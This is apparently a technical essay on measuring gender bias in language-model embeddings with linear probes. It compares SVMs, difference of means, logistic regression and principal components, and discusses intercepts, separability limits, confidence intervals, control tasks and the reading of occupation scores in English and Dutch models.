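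Carmichael and Marron (2021), in *Geometric insights into support vector machine behavior using the KKT conditions*, prove what happens at both ends of this range in general. If the two classes are the same size and C is small enough, the SVM direction is exactly the difference between the class means. If the classes are separable and C is large enough, the solution is exactly the one with the widest margin and no slack. A linear SVM can therefore give a range of directions, depending on C.

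In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) observed that people commonly leave C at a default value, and argued that the choice can be critical. The *Support Vector Machines* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends lowering C from its default of 1 for noisy data.

The effect of C depends on the length of the vectors. If we make all four vectors ten times shorter, both thresholds become a hundred times larger. The tilt then starts at a C of about 4.2 and is complete at 25, so the default of 1 gives no tilt. Adding examples lowers the thresholds, because the slack terms add up. With a hundred copies of each shortened vector, the default gives the full 45-degree tilt again.

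Stretching or shrinking individual numbers can also change the boundary, as the example with occupation between −0.1 and 0.1 showed. SVMs are not scale invariant, so scikit-learn's documentation recommends rescaling each number, for instance to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With embeddings, researchers have to decide whether to do this, because it gives a number that barely varies across words the same spread as one that varies a lot. Anyone who then scores a new word has to rescale its vector in the same way. Readers can't reproduce an SVM's gender direction unless the paper reports both C and the scaling.

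### The difference between the class means

A simpler method ignores the margin and subtracts the average of the female vectors from the average of the male vectors. In the four-word example, the averages are (2, 0) for the male vectors and (−2, 0) for the female vectors. Their difference is (4, 0), which lies exactly on the gender axis. The genderless word "engineer" scores 0.

This method also has a weakness, because its result depends on how many examples of each kind there are. Suppose stereotypical examples outnumber the others three to one, so that the male class has three engineers at (1, 1) and one nurse at (3, −1), and the female class mirrors it. The averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference, (3, 1), tilts about 18 degrees towards occupation. A researcher who collects contextual vectors from ordinary text without balancing them could easily get such an imbalance.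 The widest-margin SVM stays at 45 degrees, since extra copies of a word don't change which words are nearest the boundary.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) object to the SVM in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* because, when the classes are separable, its direction depends only on the outermost points of each class. They illustrate this with two data sets whose classes have the same outlines but different interiors, so the SVM finds the same direction in both. Projecting that direction away mixes the classes well in the data set with evenly spread points, but most of the points in the other are still easy to tell apart by class.

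Haghighatkhah and colleagues prefer the difference of means because most points lie near the mean of their class, but acknowledge that a few outliers can shift a mean far. In the four-word example, one extra male word at (2, 9) would tilt the difference of means by 37 degrees and leave the SVM unchanged. They also propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a centre point chosen to have as many examples as possible on every side. Outliers affect it less, but computing it exactly in 300 dimensions takes too long, so they recommend means in practice.

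Their drawings probably exaggerate the problem because they are two-dimensional, and in two dimensions most points in a cloud lie in its interior. In 768 dimensions, nearly all of a few thousand points lie on the outside of the cloud, so many more of them can become support vectors. The objection is stronger when the word list is short. With the 18 words that van der Wal and colleagues used, one oddly placed word near the boundary could have turned the whole direction.

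### Whether the tilt is a mistake

A case described in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes it harder to judge whether the tilt is an error. Marks and Tegmark were looking for a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose such a direction exists, and another feature has a direction that isn't at right angles to it. A classifier with the widest margin will turn away from the truth direction to cancel out interference from the other feature. The difference of means will stay on the truth direction if the other feature varies independently of truth.

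The four-word example also fits this description if being male adds (2, 0) to a vector, being female subtracts it, being an engineer adds (−1, 1), and being a nurse adds (1, −1). The male engineer is still at (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), and the other three words are also unchanged. But an engineer with no gender is now at (−1, 1), halfway between the male and female engineers. The tilted SVM scores this word 0, and the gender axis scores it −1, towards female.

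On this reading, the SVM gives the correct result for the neutral word and the difference of means gives the wrong one. The four labelled vectors are the same under both readings, so they can't be used to choose between them. Kumar and colleagues assume one of the readings when they give gender and occupation separate numbers.

The difference of means estimates how vectors move when gender changes and everything else stays balanced, while the SVM finds the boundary that separates the classes most clearly. Marks and Tegmark use a different direction for each purpose. They treat the difference of means as the direction of the feature, but to classify new examples from the same source, they correct it for the spread of the data, which amounts to LDA.

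They also have some evidence that the difference of means is closer to the direction a model uses. They moved vectors inside two Llama 2 models along different directions, so that the models would treat false statements as true and true ones as false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as genuine statements of the opposite kind. With directions from one set of statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true in the 13-billion-parameter model, and logistic regression scored 0.13. The difference of means did better in all ten comparisons on that model, and in seven of ten on the 70-billion-parameter one. These models are old and the feature tested was truth, so the result is only a reason to try the difference of means for gender.

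We can't use accuracy to choose between the directions that different classifiers find. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose a linear SVM because maximising the margin matches the aim of finding a separating boundary. They compared it with the difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network, training each on plain statements and testing it on negated ones. The differences in performance were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards in their series of models.

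Similar performance can hide very different directions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow a developer's instruction or a user's conflicting one. At their best layers, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92, and the difference of means corrected for spread 0.97. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions, ignoring its sign and averaging over layers:

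- difference of means and corrected difference: 0.022
- difference of means and logistic regression: 0.069
- corrected difference and logistic regression: 0.296

Two random directions in that model's space of 4,096 numbers would average about 0.012, so the first of these figures indicates almost no relation. Some of the gap may be noise, because the correction magnifies directions in which the vectors barely vary. The paper describes the three directions as normals to the same separating boundary, but a flat boundary has only one normal direction, so they must belong to three different boundaries.

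### Logistic regression and principal components

Logistic regression turns w·x + b into a probability of being male, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and fits w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Every example has some influence on w and b. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate the classes better than the difference of means when the means are a poor guide to where the classes divide.

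On separable data, though, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine the classifier's direction as training continues. With enough training and no penalty on large weights, the direction converges to that of the widest-margin SVM, so it tilts 45 degrees in the four-word example. If training starts from zero and the classes are the same size, the first step goes along the difference of means. Stopping early or penalising large weights can therefore leave the direction between the difference of means and the SVM's direction.

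Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so its main axis follows gender only if gender is the largest source of variation. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate clearly when they had written the statements to differ in little else. When they used the vector for each statement's last word instead of its final punctuation mark, the main components sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as those ending in *China*. Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced the risk of finding a different axis by analysing the differences within pairs. In the four-word example, their method gives the gender axis exactly.

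The table shows the tilt for each method applied directly to the words. A genderless engineer at (0, 1) scores as male if the tilt is positive and female if it is negative.

| Method | Four words | Stereotypical words tripled | One male word added at (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, large C | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| Difference of means | 0° | 18° | 37° |
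| First principal component | −13° | 0° | 78° |

Scoring the same words with both an SVM and a difference of means is an easy precaution. If the two methods put *engineer* on different sides of the gender boundary, the finding depends on the method as well as the embedding.

### The intercept

The four words are centred on zero, so b was 0 throughout. Real embeddings usually aren't centred. Suppose we add (2, 0) to every vector. The male engineer is then at (3, 1), and a word with neither gender nor occupation moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The relations between the words haven't changed, and the SVM finds the same w = (0.5, 0.5), but b is now −1.

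| Word | Vector | w·x | w·x + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| male nurse | (5, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| neutral word | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| female nurse | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| female engineer | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

If a researcher reports w·x without the intercept b, the neutral word scores 1 and looks male, the two female words score 0 and look neutral, and no word looks female. This mistake is easy to make because w is the gender direction and b seems like a technical detail. Some published scores omit b.

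The mistake moves every score by the same amount. It doesn't change the order of the words, the gaps between them, or any correlation with another measure, such as the share of women in each occupation. But it invalidates claims that depend on where zero is, including claims that a word leans male or that most occupations do.

Marks and Tegmark avoid the problem by subtracting the average of all their vectors, then using no intercept. For gender, this works if the classes are the same size. If three quarters of the examples are male, the overall average lies on the male side, and subtracting it gives the neutral word a score of −0.5, towards female. Subtracting the midpoint between the two class averages instead avoids this shift.

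Including b isn't always enough, because training can put it in the wrong place. LinearSVC, one of scikit-learn's SVM implementations, penalises a large intercept along with large weights, which can pull b towards zero. Carmichael and Marron describe a more extreme failure when C is small and the classes differ in size. In their example, with 20 points in one class and 21 in the other, the SVM assigned every point to the larger class, although its direction was still close to the difference of means. Researchers can check for such errors by scoring words that have nothing to do with gender, such as *gravel*. If the average score for a large and varied set of these words is far from zero, then zero is not a safe dividing line between male and female associations.

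## Checking the accuracy against chance, memorisation and sample size

With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two groups of words, even groups chosen at random. An SVM that sorts all its training words correctly may therefore have found nothing about gender. Accuracy on new words is better evidence, but it can be high because the classifier memorised words or relied on word endings. It can also be low because the sample is too small, even when the vectors do encode gender.

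### How many labellings a flat boundary can separate

Suppose we have n words in d dimensions and label each one female or male in any way we like. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a count of the ones that a flat boundary can separate:

N(n, d) = 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. The count holds for points in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on one line.

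The four-word example has n = 4 and d = 2, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. A line can separate the men from the women, the engineers from the nurses, or any one word from the other three. No line can separate the two stereotypical words, the male engineer and the female nurse, from the other two, because both pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0) and a separating line would have to put the midpoints on opposite sides.

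We can derive the formula by adding one word at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n words stays separable for at least one label of the new word. Both labels work if a boundary that separates the old words can also pass through the new one, because a tiny shift then puts the new word on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for N(n, d−1) labellings. Therefore:

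N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1)

Starting from a single word, which has two separable labellings, this rule builds up the sum above.

Dividing N by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that are separable. It equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is at most d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so the share is 1. If n is 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and exactly half of all outcomes have at most d heads. In a large space the change is abrupt, as the figures for BERT's 768 dimensions show:

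| Number of words | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 120 | 100% |
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

A list of 60 female and 60 male words is far below the limit of 769, so all 2¹²⁰ ways of labelling the words are separable, including the correct one. Perfect training accuracy on such a list is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues also got perfect accuracy on 15,000 GloVe words, but this came from the way they chose the labels. With that many words in only a few hundred dimensions, random labels would almost never be separable.

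Collecting more sentences for the same words doesn't get around the limit. Klein and colleagues had nearly 10,000 Dutch vectors, well above 1,538, but these came from only 62 words, and every occurrence of *moeder* (mother) has the same label. If each word's vectors were clustered tightly enough, a boundary that separated the 62 cluster centres by label would also separate all the vectors. In 768 dimensions, such a boundary exists for every way of labelling the 62 words. Real clusters are wider than this, so extra sentences constrain the boundary a little, but much less than new words would.

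Separable training data is common. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained linear SVMs on vectors from each of a language model's 28 layers, using six data sets on subjects such as sarcasm and hate speech, none of them about gender. In 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and data set, the SVM made no training errors for at least one very high value of C. They call this a diagnostic rather than a proof, because the algorithm didn't always converge. That caution matters only for the other 16 combinations, since a linear boundary with no training errors proves the data are separable even if the algorithm didn't converge.

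High separability in training is a poor guide to accuracy on new examples. On the hate-speech data, 26 of the 28 layers were separable, but the probe that Gao and colleagues recommend averaged only 71% to 77% accuracy on new examples in the six models they tested.

### Held-out accuracy and its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher trains on 87 of the 120 words and tests on the other 33. If the labels were coin tosses, the classifier would now score about 50%, because the training labels would be no help in predicting the new ones. If a classifier trained on the real labels gets 31 of the 33 right, its held-out accuracy is 94%. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 15 million attempts.

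That rules out luck, but it doesn't fix the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy on all similar words that the researcher might have tested. One standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every accuracy p for which:

|31/33 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/33)

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 31 correct answers out of 33 runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. The more familiar Wald formula, which calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy, gives 0.86 to 1.02, although no accuracy can exceed 1. With 33 test words, a classifier that scores 94% isn't reliably better than one that scores 88%.

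Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side would take about 550 test words. English may not have enough, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found only 218 gender-specific entries among 26,377 common words and phrases. Cross-validation helps because it tests every word. With 113 of 120 correct, the interval is about 0.88 to 0.97, though this is slightly too narrow because the classifiers share most of their training words.

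With contextual vectors, the number of test vectors can make the result look much more precise than it is. If a classifier gets one occurrence of *moeder* right, it will probably get the others right too. Suppose each word has m occurrences, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two occurrences of the same word. Then N test vectors are worth only this many independent ones:

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

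Klein and colleagues' 9,968 vectors average 161 per word. With ρ = 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 123 independent vectors, and with ρ = 1 to 62, the number of words. A confidence interval that treated all 9,968 as independent would be far too narrow.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Mistakes in the procedure can also raise held-out accuracy, for example if copies of test items end up in the training set. To look for such mistakes, researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, which should bring accuracy down to chance.

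*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a tool for finding biases in image collections, combines shuffled labels with a limit on dimensions. It uses a vision network to turn photographs of people with the same kind of object, such as a flower, into vectors. It then reduces the vectors for n photographs to √n dimensions, trains a linear SVM to separate women from men, and compares the SVM's accuracy with that of one trained on shuffled labels. For 400 photographs, the limit is 20 dimensions. A linear boundary in 20 dimensions can separate half of all possible labellings of 42 points, but almost none of 400 points, so the SVM can't fit random labels perfectly.

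A classifier that passes this check has found a real difference between the classes, but perhaps not the one the researcher had in mind. Wang and colleagues found that men in the flower photographs tended to appear in formal, official settings and women in staged scenes or paintings. The SVM may have separated the images by setting rather than by the people in them. That suited their purpose, which was to find differences in how the collection portrays women and men, but it would be a problem for a study meant to find a gender direction.

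If a researcher shuffles the labels of contextual vectors sentence by sentence rather than word by word, *moeder* gets a female label in one sentence and a male label in another. A probe then can't succeed by memorising the word's label, as it can with the real labels, so comparing the two accuracies would make memorisation look like evidence that the vectors encode gender.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for memorisation in 2019. Each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. *Moeder* and *oom* (uncle) might both be in class A, with *tante* (aunt) in class B. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words, so its accuracy shows how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real accuracy and the control accuracy selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on gender and 93% on the control task has a selectivity of 2 points,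 and memorisation could explain most of its success.

Splitting the data by word removes most of the need for this control. None of the test words then appear in the training data, so the probe can't predict their random labels, and the control accuracy is about 50% however well the probe memorises. The control is most useful for studies that split their vectors at random.

### Spelling, wording and grammar

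Accuracy that passes these checks can still come from features of the text that have little to do with what the model learned. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, can test for this. Klein and colleagues did something similar by following their Dutch model from the start of its training. The SVM's accuracy began at 50%, so shared word pieces, such as the *moeder* in *schoonmoeder* (mother-in-law), weren't enough by themselves to classify new words.

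An untrained model might do much better on sentence averages like Hai and Li's, because even random vectors for *man* and *woman* differ, and a probe trained on both words could detect that difference.

A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that gets only simple facts about the input and none of the model's vectors. Balp-Straffon and colleagues built one for their study of whether Llama-3.1-8B follows the developer or the user, using the type of conflict, the style of each instruction, and which side had asked for what. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the best probe and about 0.50 with shuffled labels. The probe therefore beat shuffled labels by about 47 points, but beat the surface features by only 17. For Dutch gender words, a suitable baseline could use only the last few letters, which would be enough to recognise many female words ending in *-ster*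 or *-in*.

Researchers can also test whether a probe still predicts gender after they delete the obvious cues. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, had 12 language models write stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. A separate embedding model turned each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on these vectors to predict whether the main character was female or male. They kept texts by the same model about the same occupation on the same side of the train-test split. They then deleted the characters' names and a list of gendered words, and retrained the probe. Each row of the table gives the AUC for 200 texts.

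| Texts | Full text | Names and gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |

Names and gendered words account for most of the probe's success in English and Chinese. Deleting them barely affects its accuracy in French, because French grammar still marks gender. For example, a tired woman is *fatiguée* and a tired man is *fatigué*. The probe's continued success in French therefore doesn't mean that French stories are more stereotyped.

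The 95% intervals for the English and Chinese figures are still entirely above 0.5. Stereotyped plots could explain this. Feng and colleagues print two stories about children who want to be lawyers, in which the girl holds a pretend trial in her treehouse and the boy holds his at school. But this is only one pair, chosen as an illustration, and they acknowledge that the deletion list may have missed some indirect cues.

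### When only some texts mention gender

The simplified formula given earlier for the best possible AUC assumed that gender markers separate texts perfectly. Hai and Li prove a version that drops this assumption:

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

As before, α is the share of texts with a marker, s is the distance between the centres of the male and female clusters in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

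Only the first two terms are new. If both texts in a male–female pair have markers, the difference between their scores has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2, so the male text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2). If only one text has a marker, the mean difference is s/2.

| Separation s | AUC at α = 1 | AUC at α = 0.3 | AUC at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.581 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.551 |
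| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.595 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.595 |

An AUC of about 0.76 can thus come from a model whose female and male clusters overlap heavily, if every text mentions gender, or from one whose clusters are completely separate, if only 30% of the texts do. A reader who doesn't know α can't tell which. An AUC of 1.000 is also ambiguous, because s could be 10 or 40.

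Hai and Li tested the formula on six models for gender, race, religion and age. With a marker in every sentence, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, it was between 0.67 and 0.73, below the theoretical best of about 0.755, which a probe would reach only with unlimited training data. For gender, it ranged from 0.671 in BERT to 0.715 in the largest GPT-2 model. Hai and Li also estimated s from the sentences with markers and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 in the median combination and 0.048 in the worst.

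This close fit is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the estimates of s ranged from 8 to 40, and above about 7 the predicted AUC hardly depends on s. The neutral sentences also had random labels, so most of the fall in AUC comes from how the data was built. The experiment does show that a probe trained on a few hundred sentences can come fairly close to the theoretical best.

The template sentences also exaggerate the separation. When a language model paraphrased them, the estimate of s for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8, and the AUC when every sentence contained a marker fell from 1.000 to 0.984.

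The formula assumes that the scores in each cluster are normally distributed with the same spread, that neutral texts lie midway between the clusters, and that these texts contain no information about the label. The midpoint assumption was roughly right in 22 of the 24 combinations. The last assumption is doubtful for ordinary text, where an occupation can be a clue to gender.

Hai and Li tested this with 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions, nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated. A gender probe trained only on sentences with gender markers separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. A probe trained on the neutral sentences themselves reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, and Hai and Li conclude that the vectors fully encode occupational stereotypes.

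Memorisation could also explain the score of 1.000. The split keeps sentences together only if they share both a profession and a sentence frame, so *nurse* can appear in one frame in the training set and in another in the test set. A control task with a random label for each profession would show how much this matters. The range of 0.69 to 0.87 is better evidence, but it comes from 16 professions rather than 160 independent sentences. If each profession counts once, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.15 under chance, which makes luck a plausible explanation for 0.69 but an unlikely one for 0.87.

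Stereotypes can also keep the AUC above chance when markers are rare. In another test, the labels of the neutral sentences matched the stereotype 75% of the time. As α fell, the AUC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of dropping to 0.5. A probe with an AUC of 0.65 on a real corpus may therefore be detecting only occupations.

### False alarms

To decide whether an AUC is above chance, we need to know how much it varies when the vectors contain no information. For a single test set with n₁ male and n₂ female texts, its standard deviation is:

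σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂))

With 150 texts of each kind, σ₀ is 0.033, so an AUC above about 0.555 is significant at the 5% level.

This test is easy to get wrong. Researchers often repeat cross-validation with several random splits and average the results. An earlier version of Hai and Li's test treated five such repeats as independent and divided σ₀ by √5. When they ran it on pure noise, it detected a signal in 22% to 37% of cases instead of 5%. The highest rate in the sound settings was 32%; the 37% came from a setting they had deliberately broken by letting sentences appear more than once.

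The repeats use the same sentences, so averaging them reduces the variation very little. The 5% threshold should be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. Dividing by √5 lowers it to 0.74 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds 23% of the time. Cross-validation also adds some variation, because the probes for different parts of the data share training examples.

Even without the division, the test had a false-positive rate of 7% to 11%. Hai and Li therefore multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which lowered the rate to 2% to 4%. All 24 results at α = 0.3 remain significant after this correction. A single held-out test set doesn't need it. In either case, running many tests makes at least one false positive more likely. Among sets of 24 uncorrected tests on noise, 83% to 95% had at least one.

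### Why a probe can miss gender that is there

A probe that does no better than chance is weak evidence that gender is absent, because the test set may have been too small to reveal it. For an 80% chance of detecting a given AUC at the 5% level, Hai and Li's theory requires about this many test texts:

n = 2.06/(AUC − 0.5)²

If 10% of the texts have markers and the clusters are far apart, the best AUC is 0.595 and the researcher needs about 230 texts. If s is 1, the best AUC is 0.527 and the researcher needs more than 2,700 texts. Most smaller studies would find nothing and might wrongly report that the model doesn't encode gender. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result underpowered instead of unbiased.

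The training set can be too small as well. Take a classifier that uses the difference between the class means, and suppose that every dimension has the same amount of random variation. With n training words in d dimensions, and with class centres 2m standard deviations apart, its accuracy on new words is roughly:

Φ(m²/√(m² + d/n))

The term d/n represents the error in the estimated direction, which grows with each dimension the classifier estimates. If m = 1, a classifier using the exact direction would be 84% accurate. With 87 training words in 768 dimensions, d/n is 8.8 and the accuracy falls to about 62%. Accuracy would be 77% with 1,000 words and 83% with 10,000.

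With 33 test words, the classifier has to get at least 22 right to beat chance at the 5% level. If its true accuracy is 62%, it will do so less than four times in ten. A researcher with 120 words would therefore usually miss a gender difference that is in principle strong enough to classify five out of six words correctly.

These figures are only a guide, because real vectors vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Experiments still show the same dependence on sample size. Gao and colleagues trained probes on samples of different sizes and predicted the probes' accuracy from the ratio of examples to dimensions. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, although they reported the best result over a range of penalty settings. In Hai and Li's simulations, where they knew the true separation, trained probes needed markers in about 2 to 2.5 times as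 many texts as the theory required, because they also had to learn the direction.

Probing the wrong layer can also make gender harder to detect. In the two models where Hai and Li scanned every layer, the last layer was never the best when only some sentences had markers. Choosing the best layer raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06. A more flexible classifier is less likely to help. In 72 comparisons on real vectors with no more than 300 sentences, a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 only four times, and an SVM with a curved boundary never did.

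Feng and colleagues used the full texts as a positive control, which can show whether a probe could have succeeded with the available data. Their probe trained on only about 160 texts in 1,024 dimensions, few enough for a linear classifier to separate them under any labelling. It still reached an AUC of at least 0.988 on new texts that kept their names and gendered words. The method can therefore find strong cues in a sample of this size, but it may miss weak ones, so the AUC of 0.634 for English stories without names and gendered words could well underestimate how much information about gender remains in them.

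## Scoring occupation words and reading the scores as bias

A classifier trained on words like *mother* and *father* can also score *plumber*, because its formula accepts any vector with the right number of dimensions. Researchers usually read the score as the gender that the model associates with the job. This reading assumes that the direction separating words for women from words for men also captures the model's associations about jobs, and that zero is the neutral point for jobs as it is for people. High accuracy on held-out words like *aunt* and *uncle* supports neither assumption, since none of those words names a job.

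### Carrying the axis over to other words

A single gender axis can give *waitress* and *nurse* the same score, even though *waitress* is female by definition and *nurse* only by stereotype. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) therefore gives each occupation two scores. The factual score is high for *waiter* and low for *waitress*, and the stereotype score is high for *plumber* and low for *nurse*.

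Associations that have little to do with gender can affect a score too. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022), which placed occupations on axes defined by adjectives, warns that closeness to one end of an axis can reflect any association in meaning. For example, if a corpus mentions children more often near *mother* than near *father*, a word for someone who works with children could score as female even if the corpus never mentions the gender of anyone in that job.

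Researchers can check whether an axis carries over to other words before they rely on it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) derived a gender direction from nine pairs such as she–he in four language models, then tested it on 470 first names. One classifier was trained on the names' full vectors and another on their gender scores alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first was 75.5% accurate and the second 75.2%. The classifier using only the gender score did better than the full-vector one in two of the other models and about six points worse in Mistral-7B. Classifiers using scores along a random direction were between 47% and 56% accurate.

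This is good evidence that the direction carries over to names. It doesn't show that zero is still the dividing point, because the classifier learned a new one for the names. An axis could order every name correctly and still give most of them a positive score.

The same problem arises with images. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) trained a probe on pictures of people whose gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy at one layer. They then applied it to pictures of workers seen from behind or in full gear, where its results correlated at 0.52 with those of a second method that needs no labelled pictures. They point out that the probe had learned from overt cues, which the ambiguous pictures lack. The word *plumber* similarly lacks the overt gender cues of *mother* and *father*.

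Contextual models may also have more than one gender direction. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied ELMo, an early contextual model. They swapped the gender in 400 sentences that each had at least one gendered word, and analysed how the vectors of the occupation words changed. They found two main components, whereas static embeddings have one. The first separated occupation words in male contexts from those in female contexts. The second separated words like *lawyer* and *developer* from words like *cashier* and *nurse*. An axis learned from *mother* and *father* could follow either component or a mixture of the two.

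### Occupation scores in an English model

Van der Wal and colleagues trained a small English LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it three times from different random starting points, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and probed its input embeddings, the static vectors that enter the network before it processes any context. A linear classifier trained on four fifths of the gendered words reached about 85% accuracy on the rest after the LSTM's first epoch, or full pass through the text, and about 93% after its third.

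A single number in each vector, which the team calls the gender unit, gave about 90% accuracy by itself. The gap between 93% and 90% is about one test word, because a fifth of the 82 pairs is only about 33 words. The test was also fairly easy. The 82 pairs come from 39 pairs plus their plural and capitalised versions, so unless the split kept these together, the classifier could train on *son* and be tested on *sons*.

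The gender unit mainly separated female words from all the others, while the information that distinguished male words was mainly in the remaining numbers. The team's explanation is that the model treats male as the default and predicts a female word only after explicit evidence.

They scored 54 occupations using the direction from the SVM trained on 18 words, including *John* and *Mary*. *Engineer* scored strongly male, and *nurse* and *receptionist* strongly female. They compared these scores with two other measures.

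The first measure was sentence similarity. For an occupation like *janitor*, it used 276 sentences, such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", and measured how much closer each was to the same sentence about a man than to the one about a woman. The correlation with the gender scores was about 0.6 at the end of training. The paper calls this measure downstream bias, but it compares vectors from the model's last layer, so the correlation only shows that a word's score before processing partly predicts its associations inside the model after processing.

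The model's scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with the second measure, the share of women in each occupation in the United States. If we treat the 54 occupations as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. That interval includes the correlation of 0.57 with UK employment figures that *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports for static embeddings and 62 occupations. It also includes the 0.33 that van der Wal's team got without embeddings, by counting how often each occupation occurs near female and male words. With so few occupations, we can't tell whether the model's scores track employment better than the counts do.

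The scores can also reflect things other than gender. During roughly the first third of the first epoch, they correlated more strongly with how often a word occurred in the text than with employment or nearby gendered words. The correlation with employment appeared later.

In the paper, occupation scores in the input embeddings leaned heavily towards female, but the sentence measure showed no such clear lean. This finding depends on where the zero point is, and the formula for the scores leaves out the intercept b, so the lean may be an artefact. The omission doesn't affect the two correlations.

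### Gender in a Dutch BERT

Klein and colleagues applied the same approach to a contextual model. They trained BERT from scratch for 100 epochs on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, without correcting the imbalance between women and men in the books. The SVM's accuracy passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off above 92% from about epoch 20. The model's error in predicting missing words fell suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, so gender became easy to classify at about the time the model got better at Dutch in general.

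The best single number, number 211, gave only the 77% mentioned earlier, and the SVM did about as well without it, so gender is much less concentrated here than in the English LSTM.

Klein and colleagues also trained a classifier on each number separately and measured its recall, the share of each class it identified correctly. Male recall was high for many of the numbers, while female recall ranged from below 0.1 to 0.74. They conclude that the model spreads male information across many numbers and concentrates female information in a few, much as the LSTM does.

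The same pattern could arise because the training set had slightly more male vectors than female ones. If a number contains no information about gender, an SVM does best by putting every vector in the larger class, which gives a male recall of 100% and a female recall of 0%. High male recall across many numbers may therefore mean that most of them are useless on their own for predicting gender. Repeating the analysis with slightly more female vectors than male ones would show whether class size is the cause, because the pattern would reverse if it were.

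### Occupations after male and female subjects

The main experiment used 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* (The woman is a plumber). Each pairs a subject like *hij* (he), *zij* (she) or *de tante* (the aunt) with an occupation. Klein and colleagues took the final-layer vector of the occupation word and computed its score, w·x. They read a positive score as male and a negative one as female, and counted the result as accurate if it matched the subject's gender.

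Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject's gender matched the stereotype of the job and 43.7% when it didn't. For male subjects, the figures were 93% and 40%, and for female subjects 78% and 46%.

The form of the occupation word made an even larger difference. Women appeared with both the neutral form, such as *directeur* (director), and the female form, *directrice*, while men appeared only with the neutral form because *De man is een directrice* is ungrammatical. For women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy was 83% with a female suffix and 9% without one. For women in stereotypically female jobs, it was 97% with the suffix and 60% without.

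These accuracies are easier to compare as the share of sentences in which the occupation word scored as male. This share equals the accuracy for male subjects and 100% minus the accuracy for female subjects.

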